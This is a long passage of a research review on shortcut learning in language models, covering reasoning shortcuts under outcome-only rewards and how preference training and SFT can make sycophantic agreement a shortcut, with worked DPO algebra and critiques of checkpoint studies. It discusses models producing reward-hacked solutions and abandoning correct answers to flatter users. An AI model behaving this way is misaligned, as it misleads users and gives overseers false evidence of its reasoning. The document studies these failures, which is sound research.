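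But part of this difference follows from the arithmetic. When the factor is 0, replacing the middle number never changes the correct answer, so even a model that always works step by step would appear to skip the step. The answer also stays the same half the time when the factor is 19, and one time in 19 when it is 2. Across the three factors, a perfect step-by-step model would keep its answer about 52% of the time, compared with about 8% across all problems. Only a rate above 52% would show that a model skips steps on these problems, but Wang and colleagues compare these problems with the full test set. Their experiments with errors in the data are better evidence of skipping.

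### Rewarding only the final answer

Wang and colleagues trained their models to predict the next token. Reinforcement learning could create shortcuts in another way, because it often rewards only the final answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, set out an argument for this. They distinguish C, the logical structure that a model needs to derive the answer, from S, a surface pattern that goes with the answer in training. R is the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The argument rests on two assumptions:

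1. In training, S predicts the reward so well that C adds no further information. In symbols, R ⊥ C | S.
2. S is much easier to learn than C.

A model that learns only S can then earn as much reward as one that also learns C, and should reach that reward sooner. More data of the same kind does not help. Suppose S works on a fraction η of later problems, and the model's average loss on the rest is at least δ. The overall loss is then at least (1 − η)δ, however many examples the model trained on. If S works on 70% of problems and always fails on the others, the error rate can't fall below 30%.

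Chen and colleagues argue that step-level rewards prevent models from jumping to the answer from a surface pattern. A model that does this has no valid steps to write, so it loses reward even if the answer is right.

The first assumption is very strong. A model that relies on a shortcut that is right 95% of the time misses 5% of the reward, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations showed that a network can learn the intended rule later if a fixed share of cases contradicts the shortcut. A hard problem with a thousand possible answers may have no surface pattern that predicts the right one. The second assumption fails in Wang and colleagues' error-free data, where the step-by-step rule was the easier one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is weaker in such cases. They also prove only that a shortcut solution exists. The claim that training will lead to it depends on the assumptions,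 and the bound on the loss applies only to a model that uses nothing but S.

Step-level rewards also miss some shortcuts. They rule out those that produce wrong or missing steps, provided that the grader notices. A model that writes the correct middle step and then ignores it would still get full reward. Ren and colleagues point out that a solution found by trial and error can consist entirely of valid checks, so it may also pass.

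Chen and colleagues tested the argument on 472 problems from the MATH benchmark, each in a standard version and a version with altered rules. If addition comes before multiplication, for instance, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | What training graded | Standard rules | Altered rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Final answer | 68.0 | 38.1 | 29.9 |
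| Qwen2.5 3B | Each step | 69.9 | 58.7 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Final answer | 79.2 | 43.6 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Each step | 81.1 | 73.4 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Final answer | 46.4 | 22.0 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Each step | 47.8 | 36.8 | 11.0 |

The models clearly followed a new rule better when each step was graded. But the "shortcut" in this test is the ordinary order of operations, which the models learned in pretraining and is correct almost everywhere else. To show that rewarding final answers strengthened the habit of using the ordinary order, the researchers would have to compare the models before and after that training.

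Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, controlled where the shortcut came from, though they used supervised training and a small model with 3.2 million parameters. In one of their three tasks, the model had to decide whether a + b is at least 10. In 70% of the training examples, the answer followed a simpler rule, whether a is at least 5. That rule gives the wrong answer for 7 + 1. Ordinary training gave an average robustness score of 19.4 out of 100 across the tasks, and filtering the training data raised it to 54.6. The errors therefore depended on the training examples, as they must if shortcuts explain them. However, because 70% of the examples followed the simpler rule, it was also the better guide to the training labels, so the model could have learned it without a special preference for easy features.

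### Slips, long texts and missing knowledge

Many wrong answers on unfamiliar problems come from causes other than shortcuts. Researchers can separate the causes by changing one property of a problem at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Break the correlation but keep the logic and length | The model gives the wrong answer that the shortcut predicts |
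| Slips in a long computation | Add steps of the same kind | Accuracy falls as steps are added, and the errors vary |
| Long context | Add irrelevant text but no steps | The model overlooks facts that it uses in a shorter text |
| Missing knowledge | Put the missing fact or method in the prompt | The error disappears |

Malek and colleagues generated simple tasks that they could make longer without making any single step harder. In one, a model had to decide which of four sets of values makes a logical formula true. With 16 different propositions, o1 scored 100% when the formula was at most four levels deep, 73% at eight levels and 35% at twelve, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy would fall like this if small errors accumulated over the steps.

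Another task used word problems about people exchanging apples, with four extra people irrelevant to the answer. DeepSeek R1 solved 65% of these in at least one of five attempts. After the researchers added 60 irrelevant sentences, it solved 25%. A typical addition described someone as generous and happy to share food. Such a sentence contains no number, so a rule like "use every number" could not have caused the extra errors. Models sometimes missed important statements among the irrelevant ones, which suggests that they have trouble with long texts. With only 20 problems per condition, the exact percentages are uncertain.

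Some errors come from how a model receives text. Models read tokens, which usually contain several letters. GPT-4o could count how often a word appeared in a short paragraph but solved only 15% of letter-counting problems.

To find out whether models lack the intended method or just aren't using it, Ren and colleagues told three models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to say that they couldn't solve a problem. On the hardest problems, the strictest instructions reduced the share of hacked solutions from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so the models mostly had no better method available. On competition mathematics, one version of the instructions raised the share of correct, properly derived answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models had sometimes taken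 a shortcut on problems they could solve properly.

The causes can also combine. On long logic problems, Malek and colleagues saw models look for quick ways to rule out options instead of working through the formula, and Ren and colleagues found far more hacked solutions on harder problems. In these cases the model may take the shortcut because it can't do the work, in which case removing the shortcut would not produce the right answer. Sycophantic agreement is different, because by definition the model could have answered correctly.

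### What the results of late 2026 change

The strongest models now solve problems that nobody had solved before. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The model could not have recalled this proof, because it did not exist before. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports a comment by the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

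Models have also improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment but frontier models scored under 1%, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

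These results refute the broad claim that language models can only repeat patterns from their training data and fail whenever a problem is new. They don't refute the narrower claim that a model can solve a hard problem and still fail an easier variant. Research on open problems can involve many attempts and needs only one valid proof, while a perturbation test counts every attempt. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, but it would score 5% on a perturbation test.

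It is unclear how well the narrower claim fits the newest models. The study of trivialised puzzles tested models from 2024 and 2025, and o3's score already showed no drop on the 64 puzzles that had reworded versions. Ishraq and colleagues worked mainly with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They found that hacked solutions became rarer with each successive GPT and Gemini version they compared, but that Claude Opus 4.8 produced more than Opus 4.7. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2. Researchers could test the claim directly by giving it trivialised versions of puzzles it reliably solves, particularly if they wrote those versions after its training ended.

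## How preference training can make agreement a shortcut

If people tend to choose responses that agree with them, preference training on their choices should make a model more likely to agree with people, even when they are wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found that all five assistants they tested were sycophantic across four kinds of free-form writing task, so they looked for a cause in the comparisons that developers use for training.

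Sharma and colleagues studied the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. They described the responses by features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which response people had preferred. The regression predicted correctly on 71.3% of new comparisons, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. With the other features equal, people were somewhat more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. They were also more likely to prefer a truthful one, but they sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic response over a correct one.

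Newer evidence narrows this explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined hh-rlhf along with two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came in cases where agreeing was appropriate. This bears only indirectly on sycophantic agreement, because validating a user is not quite the same as endorsing a checkable claim. Still, people who prefer agreement when the user is right are judging well, and it is less obvious how a model could learn from their choices to agree with users who are wrong.

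### How agreement gains weight

Moya and colleagues show one way preference training can make agreement a shortcut. They use a simplified model of DPO in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose there are two features, quality and agreement with the user. In each comparison, the preferred response's lead in a feature is its value minus the rejected response's value. Let μ be the list of average leads, and let Σ be the table of the leads' average squares and products.

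As long as the score differences stay small, DPO's pull on the weights is approximately

(β/2)μ − (β²/4)Σθ,

where θ is the change in the weights since the start of training and β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. The first term raises the weight of any feature that preferred responses have more of. The second pushes back as the weights grow. Training settles where the two balance:

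Σθ = (2/β)μ.

The raters' choices affect μ but not Σ. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses reverses the sign of both leads, which leaves their squares and products unchanged.

For example, let the average square be 1 for each feature and the average product 0.5, so that better responses also tend to agree more. This would happen if users were usually right. Preferred responses lead by 0.6 on quality and by m on agreement. In units of 2/β, the weights q on quality and a on agreement satisfy

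q + 0.5a = 0.6
0.5q + a = m

and so a = (m − 0.3)/0.75.

If m is 0.3, agreement gets no weight, because preferred responses agree more only as much as we would expect from their higher quality, and the weight on quality already accounts for that. If m is 0.5, agreement gets a weight of 0.27 and quality gets 0.47. The model then chooses a worse response over a better one whenever the worse one's advantage in agreement is more than 1.75 times its disadvantage in quality.

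Moya and colleagues call the two influences mean bias, which comes from m, and correlation leakage, which comes from the link between agreement and quality. In this example, at m = 0.3, they contribute 0.4 and −0.4 and cancel. If m is 0, only the −0.4 is left, and the model learns to disfavour agreement. Better responses tend to agree more, so raters whose choices show no lead in agreement must be marking it down. A positive correlation between agreement and quality therefore can't by itself make this model sycophantic.

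If the model can't measure quality, only the agreement equation is left, without its quality term, so the weight on agreement is a = m. At m = 0.3, that weight is 0.3 even though the raters gave agreement no credit. A model with a rough sense of quality gives agreement a weight between 0 and 0.3. If its estimate of the quality lead contains random error with variance v, the weight is 0.3v/(0.75 + v), which is 0.17 when v is 1.

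| What raters reward | How well the model measures quality | Average lead in agreement (m) | Weight on quality | Weight on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Exactly | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Quality and agreement | Exactly | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Quality, with a penalty for agreement | Exactly | 0 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Quality | With error (v = 1) | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Quality | Not at all | 0.3 | none | 0.30 |

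The last two rows are probably the more realistic account of how unbiased raters could produce a sycophantic model. Checking a date or a proof takes knowledge and work, while noticing that a response agrees with the user takes very little of either. The same algebra is a reason to be cautious about Sharma and colleagues' regression. If their truthfulness labels contained errors, some of the effect of correctness would appear in the regression as an effect of agreement, even if raters cared only about correctness.

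A weight on agreement does little harm while the better response also tends to be the more agreeable one. If the model in the second row is used with people who are usually wrong, the better response trails by 0.5 on agreement instead of leading by 0.5, and its average lead in score falls by about two-thirds. More comparisons of the original kind would not help, because they would only estimate the same averages more precisely.

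### Raters who judge by quality alone

In their main theorem, Moya and colleagues prove that a spurious feature "generically" receives nonzero weight if it has a nonzero average lead or is correlated with quality. "Generically" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a random choice of μ and Σ has zero probability of being one. In the example, agreement receives some weight at every value of m except 0.3.

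Suppose a rater looks only at quality and chooses a response that leads by d in quality with probability σ(1.2d), which is about 0.5 + 0.3d for small d. The rater is then more likely to choose this response than the other by about 0.6d. We can find the average lead of preferred responses in either feature by multiplying that feature's lead by 0.6d and averaging over the pairs. This gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for quality and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for agreement, so preferred responses also lead in agreement on average, even though the rater looked only at quality.

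The same thing happens with any number of features. If θ† is the vector of weights that raters use, then μ = Σθ†/2, and the solution is θ = θ†/β. A feature that raters ignore gets no weight. The exact DPO loss gives the same answer, because its formula for the probability of a preference has the same form as the one for the raters' choices.

This matters because Moya and colleagues assume that raters ignore spurious features. The theorem is correct if μ and Σ can take any values, but quality-only raters of this standard kind always produce the values for which it fails. Moya and colleagues do not work out this case, so the theorem doesn't establish that unbiased raters lead to a shortcut. They do note that the theory needs no particular model of raters. Training on the choices of raters who always pick the better response can give agreement a positive or negative weight if agreement's relation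 to quality is curved.

One of the paper's simulations uses raters who judge only quality, with spurious features correlated with quality. The weight on those features rose, overshot the predicted value and then drifted down, but it was still too high after 15,000 training steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to score differences that had grown too large for the approximation. Training time may also have contributed. In the worked example with m = 0.3, both weights start at zero and at first grow in proportion to the average leads. The weight on agreement peaks at about 0.12, when the weight on quality is 0.37, and then declines to zero. If training stops early, the model could keep a preference for agreement that longer training would remove.

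In another simulation, the difference between the two responses in every comparison was the same on a useful feature as on a spurious one. No amount of such data can show which feature the raters care about, so the model gave weight to both. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires Σ to be invertible.

The hotel experiment comes closer to real preference training. Moya and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of hotel descriptions. The preferred label always went to the hotel with the higher true value, which depended on price, distance, star rating and the amenities the guest needed. Other details, such as the building's age and the number of employees, had no effect on value but correlated with it almost perfectly. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on new pairs of the same kind, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer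 correlated with value, and 64% when they were associated with the worse hotel.

A language model can learn a shortcut from preference labels that contain no mistakes. This probably happened because the model had to weigh several facts against the guest's needs to work out a hotel's value, while the irrelevant details gave nearly the same information directly. This resembles the case where a model measures quality with error. The model also trained on the data only once, so it may not have had time to unlearn the shortcut. As a remedy, the paper proposes tie training, which adds pairs of equally good options with random labels.

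In a related test with small networks, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The result is limited evidence that more data can't remove a shortcut, because the shortcut was a much cleaner signal of quality than any of the ten features meant to convey it, with a noise level of 0.15 against 1.0. The statistically optimal predictor would have relied on the shortcut too, so this may not be shortcut bias in the sense that Hermann and colleagues use.

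### When optimisation raises agreement

A reward that favours agreement is only part of the explanation. The assistant must also produce agreeing responses often enough for training to reinforce them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out when optimising a reward makes an assistant agree more with false claims. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects it, let r be the reward, and let k be the strength of the optimisation. Ideal training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(kr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of agreement then changes by

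Cov(A, e^(kr)) / E[e^(kr)],

where the covariance and the average are over the responses that the model gave before optimisation. Agreement rises if agreeing responses are over-represented among those with high rewards.

Suppose that a model endorses a false claim in 20% of its responses, and that agreeing earns a reward of 1 and correcting earns 0. With k = 1, the share of agreeing responses rises to 0.2e/(0.2e + 0.8), or about 40%. From a starting share of 1%, the same training would raise it only to 2.7%. Preference training therefore has little agreement to amplify in a model that nearly always gives the same answer whatever the user thinks. Olmo 3 already gave way to 12% of false challenges after supervised fine-tuning, so it had more agreement to amplify.

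When optimisation is weak, the condition becomes simpler. Agreement rises if agreeing responses earn more on average than correcting ones:

E[r | A = 1] > E[r | A = 0].

Strong optimisation can reverse the result, because it favours the highest-scoring responses. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth scores 4, so agreement scores only 0.4 on average. If 20% of responses agree at the start, weak optimisation (k = 0.25) lowers that share to about 19%. Stronger optimisation (k = 1) raises it to 37%, and nearly all of that 37% comes from the few agreeing responses that score 4.

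Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are by adding user pressure to factual questions. The user either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one.

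These gaps predicted the effect of optimisation. The researchers had an assistant write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With more responses, the kept one agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This is useful support for the theory because the researchers had instructed a model to write the original agreeing and correcting responses, and a model might write quite different ones without instructions.

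The reward was higher for correction than for agreement on most prompts, yet the assistant was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. These findings are compatible because the minority of prompts where agreement scored higher can raise the overall rate of sycophancy if their reward gaps are larger, or if the model is less certain of its answers to them. Strong optimisation can also raise agreement on prompts where correction scores higher on average, as in the example with a few high-scoring responses.

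Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses to the raters' choices. If the reward model can fit those choices perfectly, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response, taken over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response to a prompt. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. For example, raters might choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is especially clear. Agreement then wins about 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the average reward slightly favours correction.

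### Wrong labels and ambiguous labels

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences, not a failure of reward modelling. If so, agreement is a poor example of a shortcut. Suppose the shop has 35 apples at closing time, but raters prefer the response that repeats the user's guess of 25. A model that learns to say 25 has correctly learned a wrong label. In the version that mentions small apples, the label of 35 is right, but the model has learned the wrong rule.

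Sycophancy can also arise when raters label every comparison correctly. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes a reward model trained on comparisons in which the chosen response usually agrees with the user. The model learns to score agreement highly, and then ranks responses wrongly on new comparisons in which the better response disagrees. The labels are ambiguous because "choose the better response" and "choose the one that agrees" both fit nearly all of them. Brittle reasoning has the same structure when a rule such as "use every number in the problem" fits nearly all the training problems.

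The reward gaps on 30–40% of prompts can't show which description is right, because they come from reward models, not raters. The gaps reflect raters' preferences only if the reward model can fit the raters' choices. Suppose that raters always favour correct answers, but the reward model can't check facts and has learned that agreement usually goes with quality. On a prompt with a false claim, the raters would prefer the correction but the reward model would still score agreement higher, so someone who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that the raters favoured agreement.

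Researchers can directly test whether the labels are wrong or the reward model has learned a shortcut by collecting comparisons in which the user is wrong and checking which response raters choose. If raters choose the agreeing response, the labels are wrong. If they choose the correction but the reward model scores agreement higher, the reward model has learned a shortcut. Changes to training should also have different effects in the two cases.

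| Change to training | If raters prefer agreement | If raters prefer quality and the model relies on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Add comparisons in which the user is wrong, judged by the same raters | Agreement persists or grows | Agreement falls |
| Use a reward model that is better at checking answers | Agreement persists | Agreement falls |
| Have raters check the facts before choosing | Agreement falls | Little changes |

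Existing evidence suggests a mixture of wrong labels and ambiguous ones. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, people sometimes chose a persuasive sycophantic response over a correct one, and those labels are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that the largest preferences for validation often came where agreement was appropriate, which fits ambiguous labels better. Both kinds of label can contribute to the weight a model gives agreement. In the worked example, a model that can't measure quality gives agreement a weight of 0.5 when m is 0.5. That weight would be 0.3 if raters judged by quality alone, so only the other 0.2 comes from the raters' own preference for agreement.

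The statistical reading of the hypothesis covers only sycophancy that comes from ambiguous labels, which can share a cause with brittle reasoning. When raters prefer agreement for its own sake, agreeing is the rule that the labels support, and a model would only learn it better from more of the same raters' data.

Reasoning data can contain errors too, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with faulty written steps, but a developer can often check a calculation with a program. If a reward based on such a check still favours wrong answers, Shapira and colleagues would consider the check badly specified. No such program can decide which of two open-ended replies is better, so developers rely on raters, who can be wrong without meaning to flatter anyone.

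A rater may choose a response that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the user's false belief. Checking facts would help with the second problem but not necessarily with the first. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared beliefs matter most when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses, because the model is then confirming or correcting the rater's own mistake. If they are right, having someone else rate the responses should make the resulting assistant less sycophantic.

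## When in training each failure appears

In theory, preference training can teach a model to use agreement as a shortcut, but this doesn't show when real assistants learn to do so. If sycophancy and brittle reasoning share a cause in training, they should appear at the same checkpoints, which researchers can test on open models.

### Agreement before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the released checkpoints of the open models SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion) on three benchmarks. SycEval challenges a model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions. An opinion benchmark counts how often a model agrees with views the user has just stated. ELEPHANT covers personal advice and counts responses that validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

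For every model and benchmark, the checkpoint after SFT scored at least 92% as high as the checkpoint after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These results are evidence against the common view, held by most of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, that preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy.

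Only SycEval measures agreement on checkable facts. Each question comes with eight challenges, each naming an invented wrong answer. The mildest only state that answer, and the most elaborate also cite a made-up paper. The table gives the percentage of challenges that turned a correct answer into an incorrect one.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
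| SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Preference training raised this rate in one of the three models. It can't have introduced the behaviour, because all three models gave way to more than half of the challenges before it. The rate also doesn't simply build up over training. SmolLM3 has an extra checkpoint between a stage of training on worked reasoning and SFT, where its rate was only 24.5%, and SFT more than doubled that.

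The 92% figure makes the later stages look less important than they are. On the opinion benchmark, a model that ignored the user's views would still side with them about half the time, so a neutral score is 50%. Olmo 3 scored 79.6% after SFT and 93.5% at the end of training. After SFT it had therefore reached 85% of its final score, but only 68% of its final excess over neutral. Of the 13.9 points gained after SFT, 11.7 came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which followed preference training.

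The stages are also hard to treat as separate causes, because much of the SFT data was written by other language models that had already been through preference training. An SFT example can therefore pass on a habit that came from another model's preference data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

### Why tests of base models disagree

The base models' scores of 59% to 78% are hard to reconcile with the results in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They gave five families of models multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's guess, an irrelevant fact, faulty worked examples and a false record of the model's own earlier answer. In four of the five families, the base model gave in to the cue on fewer than 5% as many items as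 its assistant version. The Llama 3.1 base model gave in 11 times and its assistant version 5,953 times.

Part of this gap exists because the base models had fewer correct answers to switch from. We can adjust for that by counting only the items on which a model either kept its correct answer or switched to the cue's answer. The gap is still very large on these items. The four base models switched on 0.3% to 7.6% of them, and their assistant versions on 32% to 65%.

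The two tests ask for different things.

| | Yang and colleagues (SycEval) | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the base model reads | A plain transcript or note, written for text completion | The same prompt as the assistant version |
| What it has to produce | A full answer | One letter, with no reasoning |
| What counts as giving way | Any change from right to wrong | A change from the right letter to the cue's letter |
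| Result for base models | 59% to 78% | 0.3% to 7.6%, except Qwen 2.5 at 54% |

In half of Yang and colleagues' challenges, the base model is given a transcript in which someone rejects an answer and names another, and the next line begins "Revised Answer:". The most likely continuation is the named answer, whether or not it is true. In the other half, a note above the question states the wrong answer, and repeating it is again a sensible prediction. A base model can do this without having learned anything about pleasing users. The scoring also inflates the rate of giving way for an unreliable model. If a model solves a problem on one attempt and gets it wrong on the next, the error counts as giving way even if the challenge had no effect.

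Gupta and colleagues' test probably errs in the other direction. A base model that doesn't understand the prompt and always picks A will be right whenever A is correct, with or without the cue, so it will seem to resist the cue every time. Their counts give some reason to suspect this happened. On one task, the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo 2 each had exactly 81 eligible items and kept the right answer on all of them. Four models would be unlikely to match like this by working out the answers, though the counts alone aren't enough to tell which letters they chose. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in a test of moral judgement, where base models gave almost the same verdict on every post.

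The Qwen 2.5 base model is the exception in both respects. It had 10,248 eligible items, while each of the others had fewer than 4,000, so it could evidently handle the format. It also gave way on 54% of them, more than twice the rate of its assistant version. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be because Qwen's developers used assistant models to filter and write some of its pretraining data. Another possibility is that the other base models would also give way if they could do the task.

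Gupta and colleagues tested whether a base model's activations could predict which items its assistant version would get wrong. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a prediction ranks a random item the assistant gets wrong above a random item it gets right, so 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.70 when the prompt contained a user's guess and 0.54 for the same questions without it. Adding any of the other cues made almost no difference. This is modest evidence that pretraining leaves models with some representation of a user's suggestion, even where they don't act on it in this format.

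Neither test gives a trustworthy rate for base models, but both show a high rate by the end of SFT. In OLMo 2, the share of known answers that the model replaced with the cue's answer rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during SFT. Some of that increase may come from the model learning the format. Even so, a model can follow misleading cues more than half the time before it is trained on any preference comparisons.

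### Challenges that name an answer

Blank and colleagues found that the rate at which Olmo 3 gave way more than doubled during preference training, which seems to contradict the small change on SycEval. The wording of the challenges explains much of the discrepancy. The 11 challenges behind their main result tell the model that it is wrong without offering another answer. Blank and colleagues also tried six challenges that name a wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer" followed by a letter. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each model abandoned.

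| Checkpoint | Olmo 3, no answer named | Olmo 3, wrong answer named | Tülu 3, no answer named | Tülu 3, wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5 | 97.5 | 11.4 | 71.4 |
| After preference training | 31.6 | 96.7 | 7.0 | 61.2 |
| Final | 33.0 | 94.5 | 5.3 | 65.7 |

After SFT, Olmo 3 already gave up nearly every correct answer when the user named a wrong one, so preference training could hardly raise that rate. It had plenty of room to raise the rate at which the model gave in to challenges that named no answer. SycEval's challenges always name an answer, so they mostly measure behavior that SFT had already produced.

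The studies also agree on the direction of the effect when correct answers are challenged. In both, preference training made Olmo 3 abandon correct answers more often when there was room for an increase, and made Tülu 3 abandon them less often. But it raised Tülu 3's score on the opinion benchmark by 7.2 points. Preference training therefore has no fixed effect on agreement, and the content of the preference data must matter.

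Blank and colleagues tested this by retraining Tülu 3 on its own prompts, with responses produced using the Olmo 3 developers' method. The rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 11.4% to 27.0% without a named answer, but fell from 71.4% to 59.7% with one. Since one change to the training data moved the two forms of agreement in opposite directions, a single stage of training can't be the sole origin of both.

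### Scoring the training data

To find out which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues scored samples from each training dataset by how strongly they activate a direction for sycophancy. They built the direction in the usual way, from the average difference in activations between agreeing and disagreeing answers to 450 questions about a user's opinions. They then scored a training example x as

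s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v,

where ā(x) is the average activation over the example's text, μ is the average over the sampled training data, and v is the direction scaled to length 1. In a space with two dimensions, if v is (1, 0), μ is (2, 5) and the example's average is (2.5, 4), the score is 0.5. A score of zero means that the example is typical of the training data.

SFT data and preference data had similar average scores. In SmolLM3 both averaged 0.025, in Olmo 3 the preference data scored slightly higher, and in Tülu 3 the SFT data did. But training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and in each family the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT. Yang and colleagues infer that SFT exposes a model to more sycophancy overall.

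This is only suggestive, as they say. A text can activate a direction without shifting the model's behaviour along it. The highest-scoring datasets tended to describe named people and use words like "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly track a warm tone. It also partly tracks literal agreement, since adding a lot of it made models choose "Agree" even when the user's view called for "Disagree". In Olmo 3, adding the direction barely changed how sycophantic open-ended replies were, although subtracting it made them less sycophantic.

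Average scores are also a poor guide to how preference data affects a model, because DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected responses. Two datasets with the same average score can push a model in opposite directions. In all three families, preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones. Retraining a model without the highest-scoring SFT datasets would be a more direct test.

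### Agreement from neutral preference data

Olmo 3's preference data shows how little a dataset's visible content may reveal. No human raters chose between the responses. In about half the pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, because the developers assumed that the larger model writes better answers.

Blank and colleagues looked for sycophancy in these data and found almost none. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those rewarded a model for giving in. Using a language model as a judge, they found that preferred responses agreed with the user about as often as rejected ones did (5.9% and 6.4%). When only one response endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

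Training on the data made the model more sycophantic anyway. The proposed explanation starts from the reward that DPO implicitly learns. If one teacher, C, writes every preferred response and another, R, writes every rejected one, the reward that best accounts for the labels is

ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)),

the log of how much likelier C is than R to write the response y. A student that learns this reward becomes more like C and less like R, possibly including in situations that the data never show. When challenged, Qwen3-32B gave up 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%.

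To test this, Blank and colleagues kept the prompts the same and varied the teachers. The log of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The student gave up 38.1% of its answers under challenge with the original pair of teachers, but only 0.6% when the two were swapped. Ordinary SFT on the preferred responses raised the rate to only 21.3%, so the contrast between teachers matters.

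Teacher size is a serious rival explanation, because the more sycophantic teacher was usually also the larger one. Across the 16 teacher pairs that Blank and colleagues list, the log of the ratio between the teachers' sizes accounts for about 80% of the variation, at least as good a fit as the difference in their sycophancy. Pairs in which the smaller teacher was more sycophantic gave conflicting results. OLMo 2 7B is more sycophantic than OLMo 2 32B, and preferring the smaller model gave the more sycophantic student (17.9% against 11.9%). Qwen3-4B is slightly more sycophantic than Qwen3-14B, but the student was far more sycophantic when the larger model was preferred (24.5% against 6.6%). Students may be learning a broader way of responding that stronger models share, which includes giving way.

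This is shortcut learning of a kind if the student learned to write like the larger model. That rule predicted the preferred response in these data, but it isn't what makes an answer correct. Giving way under challenge would then be a side effect of the shortcut. The rule "agree with the user" did not predict the preferred response, and would have done badly whenever the user's premise was false.

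The behaviour is therefore a poor fit for the statistical reading, which requires a spurious feature whose correlation with the right output someone could break. Blank and colleagues could not find such a feature in particular examples. Removing the 60,000 examples that a detection method ranked as most responsible did not reduce the behaviour. The student's errors depended on a faint difference spread across all the training data. An error like using every number in a word problem is easier to trace, because someone can write problems that contain an unneeded number.

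### Where reasoning shortcuts begin

Brittle reasoning can appear without training on preference comparisons. A model that repeats the solution to a famous puzzle must have been trained on text containing the puzzle, and by far the most training text comes from pretraining. Wang and colleagues trained small transformers that learned to skip their own written steps through next-token prediction alone. Cao and colleagues produced a reasoning shortcut with ordinary supervised training. These experiments don't show what share of a large assistant's errors such training causes.

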